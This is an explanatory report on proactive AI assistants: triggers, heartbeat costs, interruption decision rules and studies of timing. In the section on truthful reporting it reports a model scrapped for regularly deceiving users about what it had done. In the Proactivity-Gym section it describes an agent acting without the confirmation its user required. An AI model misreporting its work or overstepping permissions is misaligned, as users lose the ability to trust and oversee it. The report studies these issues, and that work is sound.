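With an event trigger, the email service notifies the harness when a message arrives, so the harness doesn't have to keep checking. The harness then calls the model. ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks respond to events in Gmail, the workplace chat service Slack and GitHub, where programmers share code. Each task has a trigger, a condition and a prompt. For Gmail, the condition can be a particular sender or subject line. Ordinary code can check this, so the harness doesn't have to call the model for emails that don't match.

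The filter also limits which events reach the model. Suppose the man sets up a task for emails from his recruiter, and her colleague writes from another address to move the interview to Friday. That email doesn't match the filter, so it never reaches the model. Without the filter, every email would trigger a call, including newsletters. Someone who gets 120 emails a day would trigger 120 calls, more than twice as many as a check every half hour. OpenAI limits each user to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day, so the daily limit adds no further restriction. OpenAI may also group several events into one run, which reduces the number of calls but can delay the response to the first event in the group.

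Since September 2026, some plugins have also been able to start an automation in ChatGPT when something changes in a connected app, a feature OpenAI announced alongside dots. Other companies can therefore supply new kinds of event without changing the model. But someone still has to specify in advance which events matter and what to do about them.

### Heartbeats

A *heartbeat* is a call to the model at a fixed interval with a general prompt to check whether anything needs doing. Nobody has to foresee the colleague's email, because the model can look through everything new and find the message about the interview.

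OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, is a well-documented example. It runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with the user through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. By default, its harness calls the model every 30 minutes with an instruction to read a short checklist, a text file that the user or the model can edit. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model can stay silent by replying with a fixed code word, which the harness discards. The harness also discards up to 300 characters of other text around the code word, which is useful when a chat-trained model adds a polite remark.

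OpenClaw's standard instruction also tells the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. Without it, a model that saw an old request to update the man's portfolio might bring it up again every half hour. A half-hourly heartbeat calls the model 48 times a day, so if it wrongly found something to report in only 2% of calls, the user would get about one needless message a day.

A user can restrict heartbeats to certain hours, but urgent news outside those hours then has to wait too. During the permitted hours, news that arrives at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average for the next call, and 30 at most. That delay is fine for asking "How did it go?" but may be too long for reporting a cancelled train, and halving it would double the number of calls. OpenClaw therefore also accepts scheduled jobs and outside events, and the model can create scheduled jobs itself, so one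 harness can use all four kinds of trigger.

### A timer that the model sets

To set a timer, a model writes the time of its next call in its output. In outline:

```
next_call = now
repeat forever:
    wait until next_call, or until an event arrives
    context = instructions + notes + anything new + current time
    output  = model(context)
    notes   = notes + output.new_notes

    if output.message is empty:
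        do nothing
    else if it is worth an interruption:
        send it
    else:
        store it until the user opens the app

    next_call = output.next_call, but no sooner than 10 minutes
                and no later than 24 hours from now
```

Suppose that at nine on Monday evening the man mentions his interview. His message is the event that triggers the first call. The model replies, adds a note about the interview and requests its next call for six on Wednesday evening. That is 45 hours away, so the harness brings it forward to nine on Tuesday evening. At that call the model sends nothing and requests six on Wednesday again. The harness accepts this time, and at six the model writes "How did it go?" This takes three calls. A half-hourly heartbeat would have needed 90 to reach the same moment.

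The 24-hour limit causes a call on Tuesday that achieves nothing, but it protects against errors in the timers the model sets. A system that depends entirely on those timers can stop for good after one mistake. If the model wrote the wrong year, or no time at all, the harness might never call it again. A heartbeat doesn't have this weakness, because the next call comes whatever the model wrote in the last one. The ten-minute minimum guards against the opposite mistake, where a model keeps scheduling its next call immediately and runs almost without a pause, at great expense.

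The outline keeps only one value of *next_call*, a fault that a real product would have to fix. If an unrelated email triggers a call on Wednesday morning and the model schedules its next run for Thursday, the new time replaces the one set for Wednesday evening, and the user never gets the question about the interview. The harness needs a list of timers, each stored with its reason.

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something later without being reminded. In 1990, Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel distinguished time-based prospective memory, such as taking a pill at six, from event-based prospective memory, such as passing on a message the next time one sees a friend. People are often bad at the time-based kind because they have to keep checking the clock while doing something else. A harness does this reliably, but the event-based kind is harder for it.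 If the man wants a reminder about his portfolio when the recruiter next writes, her email has to trigger a model call, and the harness has to put the right note into the context of that call. A search for notes similar to the email may miss that note, just as it may miss the rule about mornings.

A model's plan to follow up can also go out of date. If the interview moves to Friday, Wednesday's timer still goes off, and the model would ask about something that hasn't happened. Storing the reason with the timer helps only if the context on Wednesday also includes the email about the change. The model then has to compare the two and decide to wait. The need for this check is a good reason to run the model again on Wednesday instead of having it write the message on Monday for the harness to send later.

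### What a heartbeat costs

If each call has 20,000 tokens of context, a heartbeat every 30 minutes uses 960,000 input tokens a day. That is about as much text as seven or eight novels, though most of it is the same few pages repeated. Anthropic's input prices have usually been a fifth of its output prices. At that ratio, a million input tokens would cost $4 on Claude Opus 5.5, and the heartbeat would cost $3.84 a day before the model wrote anything. Producing 200 tokens of brief reasoning and a code word on each call would add 19 cents a day.

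Caching could remove most of the expense, because the instructions, tool descriptions and notes hardly change between calls. Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens stay the same and the notes change once a day. On Anthropic's usual terms, caching tokens for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, caching them for an hour costs twice the normal price, and reusing them costs a tenth. Each reuse restarts the five-minute or one-hour period.

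| Arrangement | Reading cost per day | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, no caching | $3.84 | $115 |
| Opus 5.5, results saved for five minutes | $4.70 | $141 |
| Opus 5.5, results saved for an hour | $0.87 | $26 |
| Haiku 5.5 at every call, Opus 5.5 at four of them | $0.42 | $12 |

The five-minute cache makes a half-hourly heartbeat more expensive, because the developer pays extra on each call to save results that expire 25 minutes before the next one. OpenAI's 30-minute guarantee is barely long enough for that heartbeat, so a developer might run it every 25 minutes instead. Even the hour-long cache saves almost nothing if the harness writes the current time at the top of the context, because everything after the time counts as new text.

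In the last row, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, reads everything first and calls the larger model only if something seems to need attention. At the same ratio of prices, its input costs $0.10 per million tokens, so all 48 checks cost less than ten cents. Each call to the larger model costs eight cents, so the filter is cheaper than the cached large model only if it makes nine or fewer of these calls a day. A more selective filter saves money but is more likely to miss something. If it misses the email about Friday, the large model never receives it, and nobody notices the mistake until the man turns up on the wrong day.

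Shortening the context can matter as much as either method. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat can carry about 100,000 tokens if it includes the whole conversation, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 if it runs separately. Without caching, the first costs $19.20 a day and the second less than a dollar. But a short context leaves out information the model might need to judge whether something matters.

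These figures cover only the checking. When the model finds something, such as a better internet deal, it may have to read dozens of web pages, which can easily cost more than the day's heartbeats. At 42 cents per user per day, checking alone would cost about $152 billion a year for a billion users, three times what OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026. List prices may be well above a company's own costs, and most people would need fewer than 48 checks a day. Still, it isn't surprising that companies offered always-on agents to subscribers first.

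### Work done between conversations

Software can also call a model between conversations to prepare for a question that the user hasn't asked yet. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, studied this kind of preparation. Normally a model receives the background material and the question together, and it does all its reasoning while the person waits. The researchers divided the work into two steps:

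*S*(*c*) → *c*′, before the question arrives

*T*(*q*, *c*′) → answer, after it arrives

Here *c* is the background, *q* is the question, and *S* is a call in which the model works out what might follow from the background and writes it down as *c*′. The final call, *T*, can then be short. On Tuesday night, for instance, a model could read the recruiter's email, look up the address and find the last train that would arrive in time. If the man asked over breakfast when he had to leave, most of the answer would be ready.

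To test the idea, the researchers separated the background of mathematics problems from the question. Models that worked on the background first reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level problems and up to 18% on harder competition problems. On the school-level problems, the advantage disappeared when the models could reason at length after seeing the question, so preparation mostly replaced later reasoning rather than adding to it.

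The average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5 when ten questions about the same background shared the preparation. This assumes that a token generated while someone waits costs ten times as much as one generated in idle time. That ratio is reasonable for a company whose machines are partly idle at night, but it is far larger than the twofold difference implied by the 50% discount Anthropic gives customers for work that can wait. Preparation also worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background. A personal assistant would often predict the wrong question and waste the preparation.

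None of this initiates contact, since the person still asks the question. But the same background call can give the model a reason to write to the person. If the model discovers on Tuesday night that the only suitable train isn't running, it could send a warning, and a developer who already lets it prepare an answer would need to add very little to make that possible.

### From scheduled tasks to always-on agents

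The simplest of these methods reached ChatGPT first, when OpenAI introduced a test version of scheduled tasks in January 2025. The tasks ran on GPT-4o, and each user could have ten active at once, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT*. Pulse followed in September. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI said that "ChatGPT can start the conversation" and argued that a product that only answers is limited by what people know to ask for. Users could still steer Pulse's research by saying what they found useful.

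Pulse was a separate idea only briefly. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted by SQ Magazine, that it was bringing what it had learned from Pulse back into scheduled tasks. It had found that unprompted help was most useful when it was personal, led to action and let the user steer it. People had also used tasks heavily once OpenAI put them in the Pulse screen. OpenAI gave no figures in the statement, but the finding is plausible, because even a well-chosen daily page of research leaves the user to act on it.

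By late 2026 the main products differed a good deal in what could start them:

| Product | What starts it | What it reads | Who can use it | Limits its maker mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A set time, or an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | The task's instructions, earlier runs, connected apps | All plans, but no event triggers on Free or Go | 3 to 15 active tasks, depending on the plan |
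| ChatGPT Pulse (2025) | A daily schedule | Chats, feedback, email and calendar | Pro subscribers on phones, at launch | May suggest things the user has already done |
| OpenAI's dots | Goals the user has set, and changes in connected apps | Whichever of more than 4,000 apps the user connects | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | Heavy use of computing; some actions need approval |
| Claude Duet | A clock for the morning brief, then monitoring through the day | Connected apps | Pro and Max subscribers in the US, from a waitlist | A research preview that shares Claude's usage limits |

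The entries for Pulse draw partly on *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* by Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business at the time, and on Windows Report's *ChatGPT Pulse*. The latter relayed OpenAI's warning that Pulse may bring up tasks the user has already finished. This is another form of the out-of-date timer problem, since research done overnight can't account for a restaurant the user books at breakfast.

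According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the fuller Japanese version of *Introducing dots*, a dot has its own cloud computer and can work towards the user's goals around the clock. The computer can keep files and a web browser open between calls to the model, GPT-6 Astra, but the model runs only during those calls. An agent that ran every few minutes would look much the same to the user as one that ran continuously.

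At the launch on 29 September 2026, only Pro and Business Premium customers and companies in an Enterprise test could have a dot. Pro starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). When Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) asked about the restriction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that dots need a lot of compute and that a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI tested dots with some Plus subscribers in November and opened them to all of Plus on 2 December, at no extra charge. Samir Ahmed, who led the work, credited the expansion to more capable models that need fewer tokens for the same job.

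The costs in the earlier example fit this explanation. A half-hourly check with a large model and no caching cost $115 a month, more than the cheapest Pro plan. Using a small model as a filter cut that to $12, which would fit into a $20 subscription but leave little for the work that follows. OpenAI's costs and methods will be different, and Ortiz gives another reason for the delay in Europe, regulatory approvals. But a background feature's use isn't limited by how much time the user spends with it, so unlike a chat window, it can keep costing money while the user is asleep.

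Meta's consumer agent, Muse, is free, and the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. If checking cost $12 a month per person and Meta took 2% of each purchase, a user would have to spend about $600 a month through Muse to cover it. In June 2025, Google added scheduled actions to its Gemini app for paying subscribers, who were limited to ten active at a time.

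There is little public evidence so far about how well these systems work. Platformer's Casey Newton tested a dot that turned down a radio interview because it clashed with his schedule and helped fill in an insurance form by finding his lease and searching city websites. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, set up a dot that began sending her notifications without further instructions, and some of what it found amazed her. These are journalists' early impressions, and neither journalist counted the useless or wrong messages.

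Truthful reporting also matters more when nobody watches a model work. Someone who asked for a document can look at it, but someone who gets an unexpected text saying that a refund is on its way may not know where to check. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Altman and other executives stressed that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. OpenAI has since added a view of background activity to the ChatGPT app, where users can watch, stop or redirect what a dot is doing.

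Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a more restrained product for professionals and small business owners. Duet sends a short brief each morning on an ordinary schedule. For the rest of the day, it monitors the user's apps and is meant to write only when something needs the user's attention. Anthropic says it designed Duet around Opus 5.5 so that Duet could judge what needs the user and what can wait. On a quiet day, almost all model calls after the morning brief should therefore end without a message.

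## Deciding whether a message is worth the interruption

A timer can trigger a model call at six on Wednesday evening, but it can't show whether the man wants to be asked about his interview. He may be in a meeting, or he may have done badly and not want to talk. The model has to choose between "How did it go?" and the silence option. A rule for such choices long predates language models, and researchers still build on it.

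### Weighing a message against its cost

Horvitz developed the rule at Microsoft for LookOut, an add-on to the company's email and calendar program (*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, 1999). When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft, depending on the estimate. To let LookOut choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the system acts and whether the user wants the help.

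Three quantities are enough to decide whether to send a message. *B* is the benefit of help the person wants, *C* is the harm from a message they don't want, and *I* is the disruption from being interrupted, which occurs in both cases.

| | The person wants the help | The person doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends a message | *B* − *I* | −*C* − *I* |
| The system stays silent | 0 | 0 |

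If *p* is the probability that the person wants the help, the expected value of sending the message is

*p*(*B* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)(−*C* − *I*) = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I*

Silence is worth zero, so the system should send the message when this is positive, which means when

*p* > (*C* + *I*) / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* is 10, *C* is 2 and *I* is 1, in any unit, since only the ratios matter. The threshold is 3/12, or 0.25. If the man is in a meeting and *I* is 6, the threshold rises to 8/12, or 0.67. A message with a 50% chance of being welcome is worth sending on a quiet evening but not during the meeting. If *I* were 10, the threshold would be 1, and even help he certainly wanted would not be worth the interruption.

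The threshold of 0.25 follows from the values in the example, where a welcome message gains 9 and an unwanted one loses 3. Up to three in four of the messages just above this threshold will be unwanted. LookOut's users could also set a threshold directly, without giving values to the outcomes, but Horvitz points out that doing so still assumes something about those values. A developer who accepts three unwanted messages for each welcome one is assuming that the welcome one does three times as much good as each unwanted one does harm.

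Silence can also do harm. If the man's train isn't running and he will miss an appointment, saying nothing might count as a loss of 20. Adding this to the bottom of the fraction lowers the threshold during the meeting to 8/32, so 0.25 is enough again. The rule can therefore allow a message at eight in the morning about a cancelled train and hold back a question about the interview.

LookOut could also ask before acting, which adds a third option and a second threshold. Suppose an assistant could move the man's dentist appointment to make room for the interview. Moving it is worth 9 if he wants it moved and −21 if he doesn't. Asking first is worth −1 if he doesn't want it moved and 7 if he does, rather than 9, because he has to answer. With these values, the assistant should do nothing when *p*, the probability that he wants it moved, is below 0.125, ask when *p* is between 0.125 and 0.91,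 and move the appointment without asking only when *p* is higher.

But a question interrupts too, and a quieter signal might serve the same purpose while interrupting less. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for group discussions that can either speak up or raise a hand and wait for permission. People's average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 when it spoke up to 4.70 when it raised a hand, while they rated its timing about the same. They always tried the hand-raising version second, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the agent.

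The rule is only as reliable as its inputs. *B*, *C* and *I* are guesses, and *p* is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that people want about a quarter of the messages the system gives a probability of 0.25. A chat-trained model usually doesn't calculate any of these values. It writes either a message or the code word for silence, and the threshold is implicit in its weights and instructions.

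### Waiting for a better moment

A system that stays silent now can still speak later, so silence is usually worth more than zero. Suppose the man is in the meeting, where interrupting him would subtract 6 from the value of sending the message, and there is an 80% chance that he wants it, which is above the threshold of 0.67. Sending the message now is worth 8 − 0.4 − 6 = 1.6. When the meeting ends in an hour, the interruption will subtract only 1, so sending the message then will be worth 6.6 if it is still just as useful. Waiting is better as long as the message keeps more than 37.5% of its benefit. "How did it go?" will easily keep that much after an hour, but news that his train leaves in ten minutes will not.

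Waiting can also supply information. If *p* is only 0.2, sending a message on a quiet evening has an expected value of −0.6. But if an email later that evening is certain to show whether the man wants help, the system can wait for it and then write only if he does. This is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The full rule is therefore to send the message now only if

value of sending now > the larger of 0 and the expected value of the best later chance

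Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, call this the option value of waiting. They treat staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as options in a single decision that the system repeats at every opportunity. By their definition, a reminder the user requested involves no proactive decision, even though it contacts the user, because the user already chose the time.

LookOut waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading an email. To set the delay, Horvitz measured how long several users spent on an email before they opened the calendar. The preferred delay grew with the length of the email, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. If the user didn't respond to the offer, LookOut's animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

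An assistant that works all day has more moments to choose from, but it has to predict which ones will suit the user. A calendar can show the harness that a meeting ends at four, but not that the user will spend the next hour upset about what somebody said. Holding non-urgent messages until the user next opens the app avoids much of this guessing, because the user chooses when to see them.

### Why a small error rate produces so many bad messages

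A half-hourly heartbeat runs 48 checks a day. If nothing needs attention and the model wrongly sends a message at 5% of those checks, the user gets an average of 2.4 unwanted messages a day, or about 17 a week. A 5% error rate would be respectable in many other tasks.

The share of messages that are welcome depends heavily on how often there is something worth saying. Suppose there is something the man would want to know at one of the 48 checks, and the model detects it 90% of the time. On an average day he gets 0.9 welcome messages and 2.35 unwanted ones, so 28% of what he receives is welcome. That is just above the threshold for a quiet evening and far below the one for a meeting. To reach 67%, the model would have to cut its false alarms to slightly under 1% of checks.

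Overall accuracy hides this problem. A model that never sent a message would be right at 47 of the 48 checks, or 98% of the time, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore often report two figures: recall, the share of real opportunities at which the system sends a message, and the false-alarm rate, the share of other moments at which it sends one.

The formula may also understate the harm done by the 2.4 messages, because it counts each one separately. A person who has ignored two pointless messages in a morning may not read the third, even if it is about a cancelled train. The harm *C* then grows with every mistake, and the benefit *B* of later messages shrinks.

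### Teaching and testing the judgement

LookOut learned its estimate of *p* from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. It could also keep learning by recording which emails led its user to open the calendar. This worked because the task was narrow and the user's next action showed fairly well whether they had wanted help. For a general assistant, researchers have to create examples of when to stay silent as well as when to help, because chat data contains very few.

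*LLAMAPIE* (2025), which describes an assistant that whispers into its wearer's earbuds, uses a language model to write such examples. The model is prompted to write long, natural dialogues between the wearer and other people. The assistant may whisper only one to three words at a time and should stay silent in many of the exchanges. It may repeat something the wearer ignored only if it is still relevant, and never more than twice. The wearer never addresses the assistant, so it can't rely on questions to know when to speak.

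Proactive Agent, which Lu, Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses a person's activity at a computer to find opportunities to help. According to Oh and colleagues, its benchmark measures whether a system proposes a suitable task at a suitable moment, but not whether it then does the task well.

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built into smart glasses and a phone. It might show the time of the next bus when the wearer comes near a stop. Filming all the time would use too much power, so low-power sensors for sound, movement and location run continuously, and the system turns to the camera when it needs more information. A model that can read images then combines the sensor data with the wearer's preferences and decides whether to help. Filming less often did little harm while people kept still, but it missed important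 events when they moved around.

ProAgent predicted the need for help up to 27.7% more accurately than earlier systems, with up to 20.5% fewer false detections. In a study with 20 people, 85% were satisfied with it and willing to use it in daily life. When Yang and colleagues gave existing models ten examples and asked them to decide when help was needed, the models offered unnecessary help and also missed moments when somebody needed it. Making these models offer help more or less often would correct one fault and worsen the other.

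Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, measured both faults in voice agents. Their benchmark, ProVoice-Bench, has 1,182 recordings, balanced between cases that call for a remark and those that call for silence. In some, the agent has to notice that a speaker needs something, or that a statement contradicts information on the user's phone. In others, the user has asked it to listen for a topic or a sound, such as an alarm. A language model wrote the scenes and the phone's contents, and speech software produced the voices.

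| Model | Spoke when it should | Spoke when it should have been silent |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1 | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| Step-Audio-R1, reasoning first | 87.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning first | 74.2% | 16.9% |
| Mimo-Audio | 49.1% | 25.5% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning first | 74.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.8% | 37.7% |

Without reasoning, Step-Audio-R1 spoke nearly every time. Reasoning cut its false alarms by two thirds and lowered its recall slightly. But in the sound task, reasoning made all three models that could use it worse at staying quiet, and Qwen3-Omni's false alarms rose from 40% to 68%. Reasoning seems to help when the decision depends on what people said or what is on the phone, but it may make a model more likely to read meaning into background noise.

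Even the best false-alarm rate in the table, 16.9%, is too high for daily use, since 48 uneventful checks would produce about eight unwanted messages. In the benchmark, where about half the cases warrant an interruption, roughly 81% of Qwen3-Omni's interruptions are justified. If only one check in 48 warranted an interruption, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 9%. This comparison is pessimistic because the benchmark's silent cases include deliberate near misses, and most half hours in a real day are easier to judge. The table's seven rows also cover only open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models would probably do better.

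### Relevant, but too early

A model may correctly identify useful information but offer it at the wrong moment. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues fixed the message and asked only when it should appear. They criticise earlier tests for relying on invented conversations or on judges who had not taken part in them. In *Inner Thoughts* (CHI 2025), for example, Liu and colleagues had outsiders review transcripts.

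In one study, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, planning trips or discussing research. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 messages with facts that could have helped, such as a cheaper place to eat seafood. Each member of the group then marked the best point in the conversation for each message and the range in which it would have been acceptable, or said it shouldn't appear at all. For 77% of the messages, at least one point was acceptable to everybody, but everybody chose the same best point for only 30%.

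The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the realistic version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and had to decide after each turn whether to post the message. Its first "yes" was final. Other versions let it see five turns ahead or the whole conversation. A separate group of people who had not been in the conversations also made the decision live.

| Who decided, and what they could see | Chose a participant's best point | Chose a point acceptable to at least one participant |
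|---|---|---|
| Models, conversation so far | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People, conversation so far | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When models deciding live mistimed a message, they nearly always posted it too early. They posted 46.4% of the messages before anyone would have found them acceptable, and 1.0% after it was too late for everyone. On average they posted 27% of the way through a conversation, while the participants preferred about 49%.

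The researchers also had a model classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave for speaking. In 92.8% of cases, the reason was that the message fitted the discussion, and in 7.0% it was that the moment was good. The models weighed waiting in only 0.14% of cases. They seem to leave the option value of waiting out of the decision almost entirely. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined a model's answer, but the early messages fit the same explanation.

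Models speak too early partly because they have to decide so often. If the right moment comes after 20 turns, and a model has a 3% chance of wrongly choosing to speak at each of them, it will speak too early 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). The people who decided live followed the same rule, and 39.7% of their choices were too early, so the models' disadvantage is real but fairly small. The participants had also chosen their points after the conversation was over. During a discussion of flights, nobody could have known that the group would turn to hotels 12 turns later.

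An always-on assistant has the same difficulty, with 48 decisions a day in place of the 52 turns in a typical conversation. A developer might reduce its errors by asking the model "Will there be a better time to send this before it stops being useful?" instead of "Is this message relevant?" The model would probably answer "yes" to the relevance question on Monday, when the man first mentions his interview. The question about timing is closer to the full rule. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a prompt, though they suggest building systems that explicitly weigh acting now against waiting.

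How such tests are scored also affects what developers aim for. Many earlier tests accept any remark within a fixed time window around the reference point. *FLUID* (2026) argues that this can count remarks made before anyone could have known they were needed, and reject later ones that would still have helped. It opens the window when the user's turn ends or at the first sign of a need, and closes it when help is no longer useful. Within the window, the score depends on how timely the remark is, so a system that always spoke at the last tolerable moment would no longer get full marks.

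### Why there is no agreed reward

If a developer could measure how good each unprompted message was, online reinforcement learning could teach a model when to send one. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (Tao An, 2026), a survey of always-on assistants, finds no shared and validated reward for this. Researchers studied the downsides of interruptions carefully between 1999 and 2017, but their systems couldn't do much after interrupting. The agents of 2024 to 2026 are capable, but research on them rarely cites the earlier studies. Researchers have rediscovered some of the downsides, such as false alarms, mental effort, bad manners and computing use, without combining them into one measure.

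Health apps have made more progress on deciding when to send a message. The developer of a walking app can pick several moments a day, randomly choose whether to send a suggestion at each one, and count the steps people take in the next half hour. People might have walked anyway, so the developer compares the moments with and without a suggestion to see whether the suggestions work and at what times. Tao An says such methods already learn timing in use, with an outcome that researchers have validated.

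A message like "How did it go?" has no objective measure of success comparable to a step count, and the man's reactions are an unreliable substitute. If he opens the app and spends twenty minutes in it, the company may count the message as a success even if that time was wasted. Giving more weight to explicit ratings would help a little, but asking for one after every message adds another interruption. The effect of not sending a message is even harder to measure, because he has nothing to rate.

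Tang and colleagues conclude that scoring well at classifying recorded moments doesn't predict how much a system helps in use. Each message the system sends changes what happens next, including how the person reacts to the next message. To learn the value of a message, a developer would have to compare similar moments with and without one, over a period long enough for annoyance or trust to build up. Tao An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interruptions, and has tested its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The scores differed across a set of reference strategies, which is a necessary first step, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

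### Good work does not guarantee good timing

A simulation can substitute for a measured reward. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, which has 10 scenarios of 7 to 10 simulated days, with deadlines, incoming messages and a simulated user who gives or refuses permission. They ran nine models with up to three harnesses each, for a total of 23 configurations. They also used three versions of the user, which differed in how much they delegated. Each configuration completed 90 runs.

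In each scenario, two tasks compete at one point. In the shopping scenario from the first section of this report, Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the monitor purchase takes 10 minutes, and discussing the warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add a warranty at any time in the next 30 days. To pass, the agent has to take up the purchase now and explicitly put off the warranty.

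The quality of an agent's work was only weakly related to whether it passed this test. The correlation across runs was 0.31, which means that a straight-line prediction of one from the other accounts for about 10% of the variation. The correlation is low partly because each run simply passes or fails on timing. The agents chose the right task to do first in 44.3% of runs but explicitly deferred the other in only 10.8%, and an agent that left the warranty for later without saying so failed. The test therefore measures how agents set priorities, which is related to choosing when to interrupt but isn't the same.

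Claude Opus 5, the best model, passed 62.2% of the time with the OpenClaw harness and 41.1% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers. Every other model averaged below 20%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 10.0% to 17.2%. Newer models may do better, but the gap between the two harnesses suggests that all these scores depend on the harness as well as the model.

Proactivity-Gym also shows a danger in letting a model supply the missing reward. Two judge models rated how much a user would trust each agent, and their ratings closely followed the quality of the work, with a correlation of 0.70. The judges were fairly tolerant of agents that acted without permission or asked when they had been told to go ahead, but people were much less tolerant of them.

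Thirty students and professionals, most of whom had used AI agents, read logs of what an agent did over a simulated week. In one log, the user of a language-learning app tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterwards, although the time was free and the entry was correct. On average, a single such misstep, or a needless request for approval, lowered trust by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. Returning to the agreed behaviour raised it by only 1.27 points. In the log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

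The same people tolerated mistakes in work that didn't disturb them. They accepted correct help that competed with their current task only 26.7% of the time, but accepted work done overnight 97.8% of the time, even when they would have to correct it in the morning. They still preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of answers when immediate help would take just ten minutes to review and wouldn't put a deadline at risk. One participant who preferred immediate help wanted to be able to correct the agent before it went too far wrong.

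The participants judged written stories and did not experience the consequences themselves. They may have been stricter than they would be with an assistant that had already saved them hours. Even so, the results suggest that the harm *C* includes more than brief annoyance, because one badly judged action makes people less willing to accept the next good one.

### What happened when people worked with such systems

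*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional programmers doing their ordinary work in a code editor made by JetBrains, which also employed two of the researchers. An assistant in the editor offered improvements at three points: after an unclear request, after the programmer rejected an AI edit, and after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history.

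The assistant made 229 offers. Programmers took up 52% of those made after a commit and dismissed 62% of those made after a declined edit. Under the rule, one explanation is that an interruption disrupts people less when they have just finished something. But *p* probably differed too, since a person who has just rejected the AI's work is less likely to want more of it. These explanations can't be separated in this study because the assistant also offered different things at the different moments.

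Programmers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret an unprompted suggestion and 101.4 seconds to interpret an answer they had asked for. Good timing may explain part of the difference, but people may also ask about harder things than an assistant brings up unprompted. In an earlier experiment, *Need Help?* (2024), programmers with a proactive assistant tended to pass more tests than those with a plain chat window, but too many suggestions distracted them.

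Another approach is to let people choose when the system should speak. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), a study published by Google DeepMind, 16 people spent a week with an editor in which they could create AI partners and set each one's role and when it should speak. Four ready-made partners offered ideas, evidence, counterarguments or warnings about faulty logic. The software monitored the text and activated a partner when its conditions were met. A writer could therefore delay counterarguments until a draft was finished, a preference that would be hard for a model to infer.

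Groups are more complicated because one message interrupts several people, who may disagree about its value. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) followed an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The researchers all work at Google but don't name the company they studied. The agent took part in team chats and documents, could file bug reports and arrange meetings, and wrote to people privately. It produced more than 11,000 responses, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams.

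People welcomed some of the agent's unrequested help. The agent suggested a meeting when a chat discussion had gone on too long, and it asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. It told one employee that their work had drifted from the team's plan, which the employee appreciated. It also found an obscure bug in a way that one engineer thought no human would have tried.

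Very similar actions were unwelcome elsewhere. When colleagues were having a lively and useful debate, the agent offered to arrange a meeting to settle it. One participant noted that someone then had to decline a meeting neither colleague had wanted. The agent could count messages but had trouble telling a quarrel from a good discussion. It also took sarcasm literally and wrote privately to at least one person about the tone of a joke.

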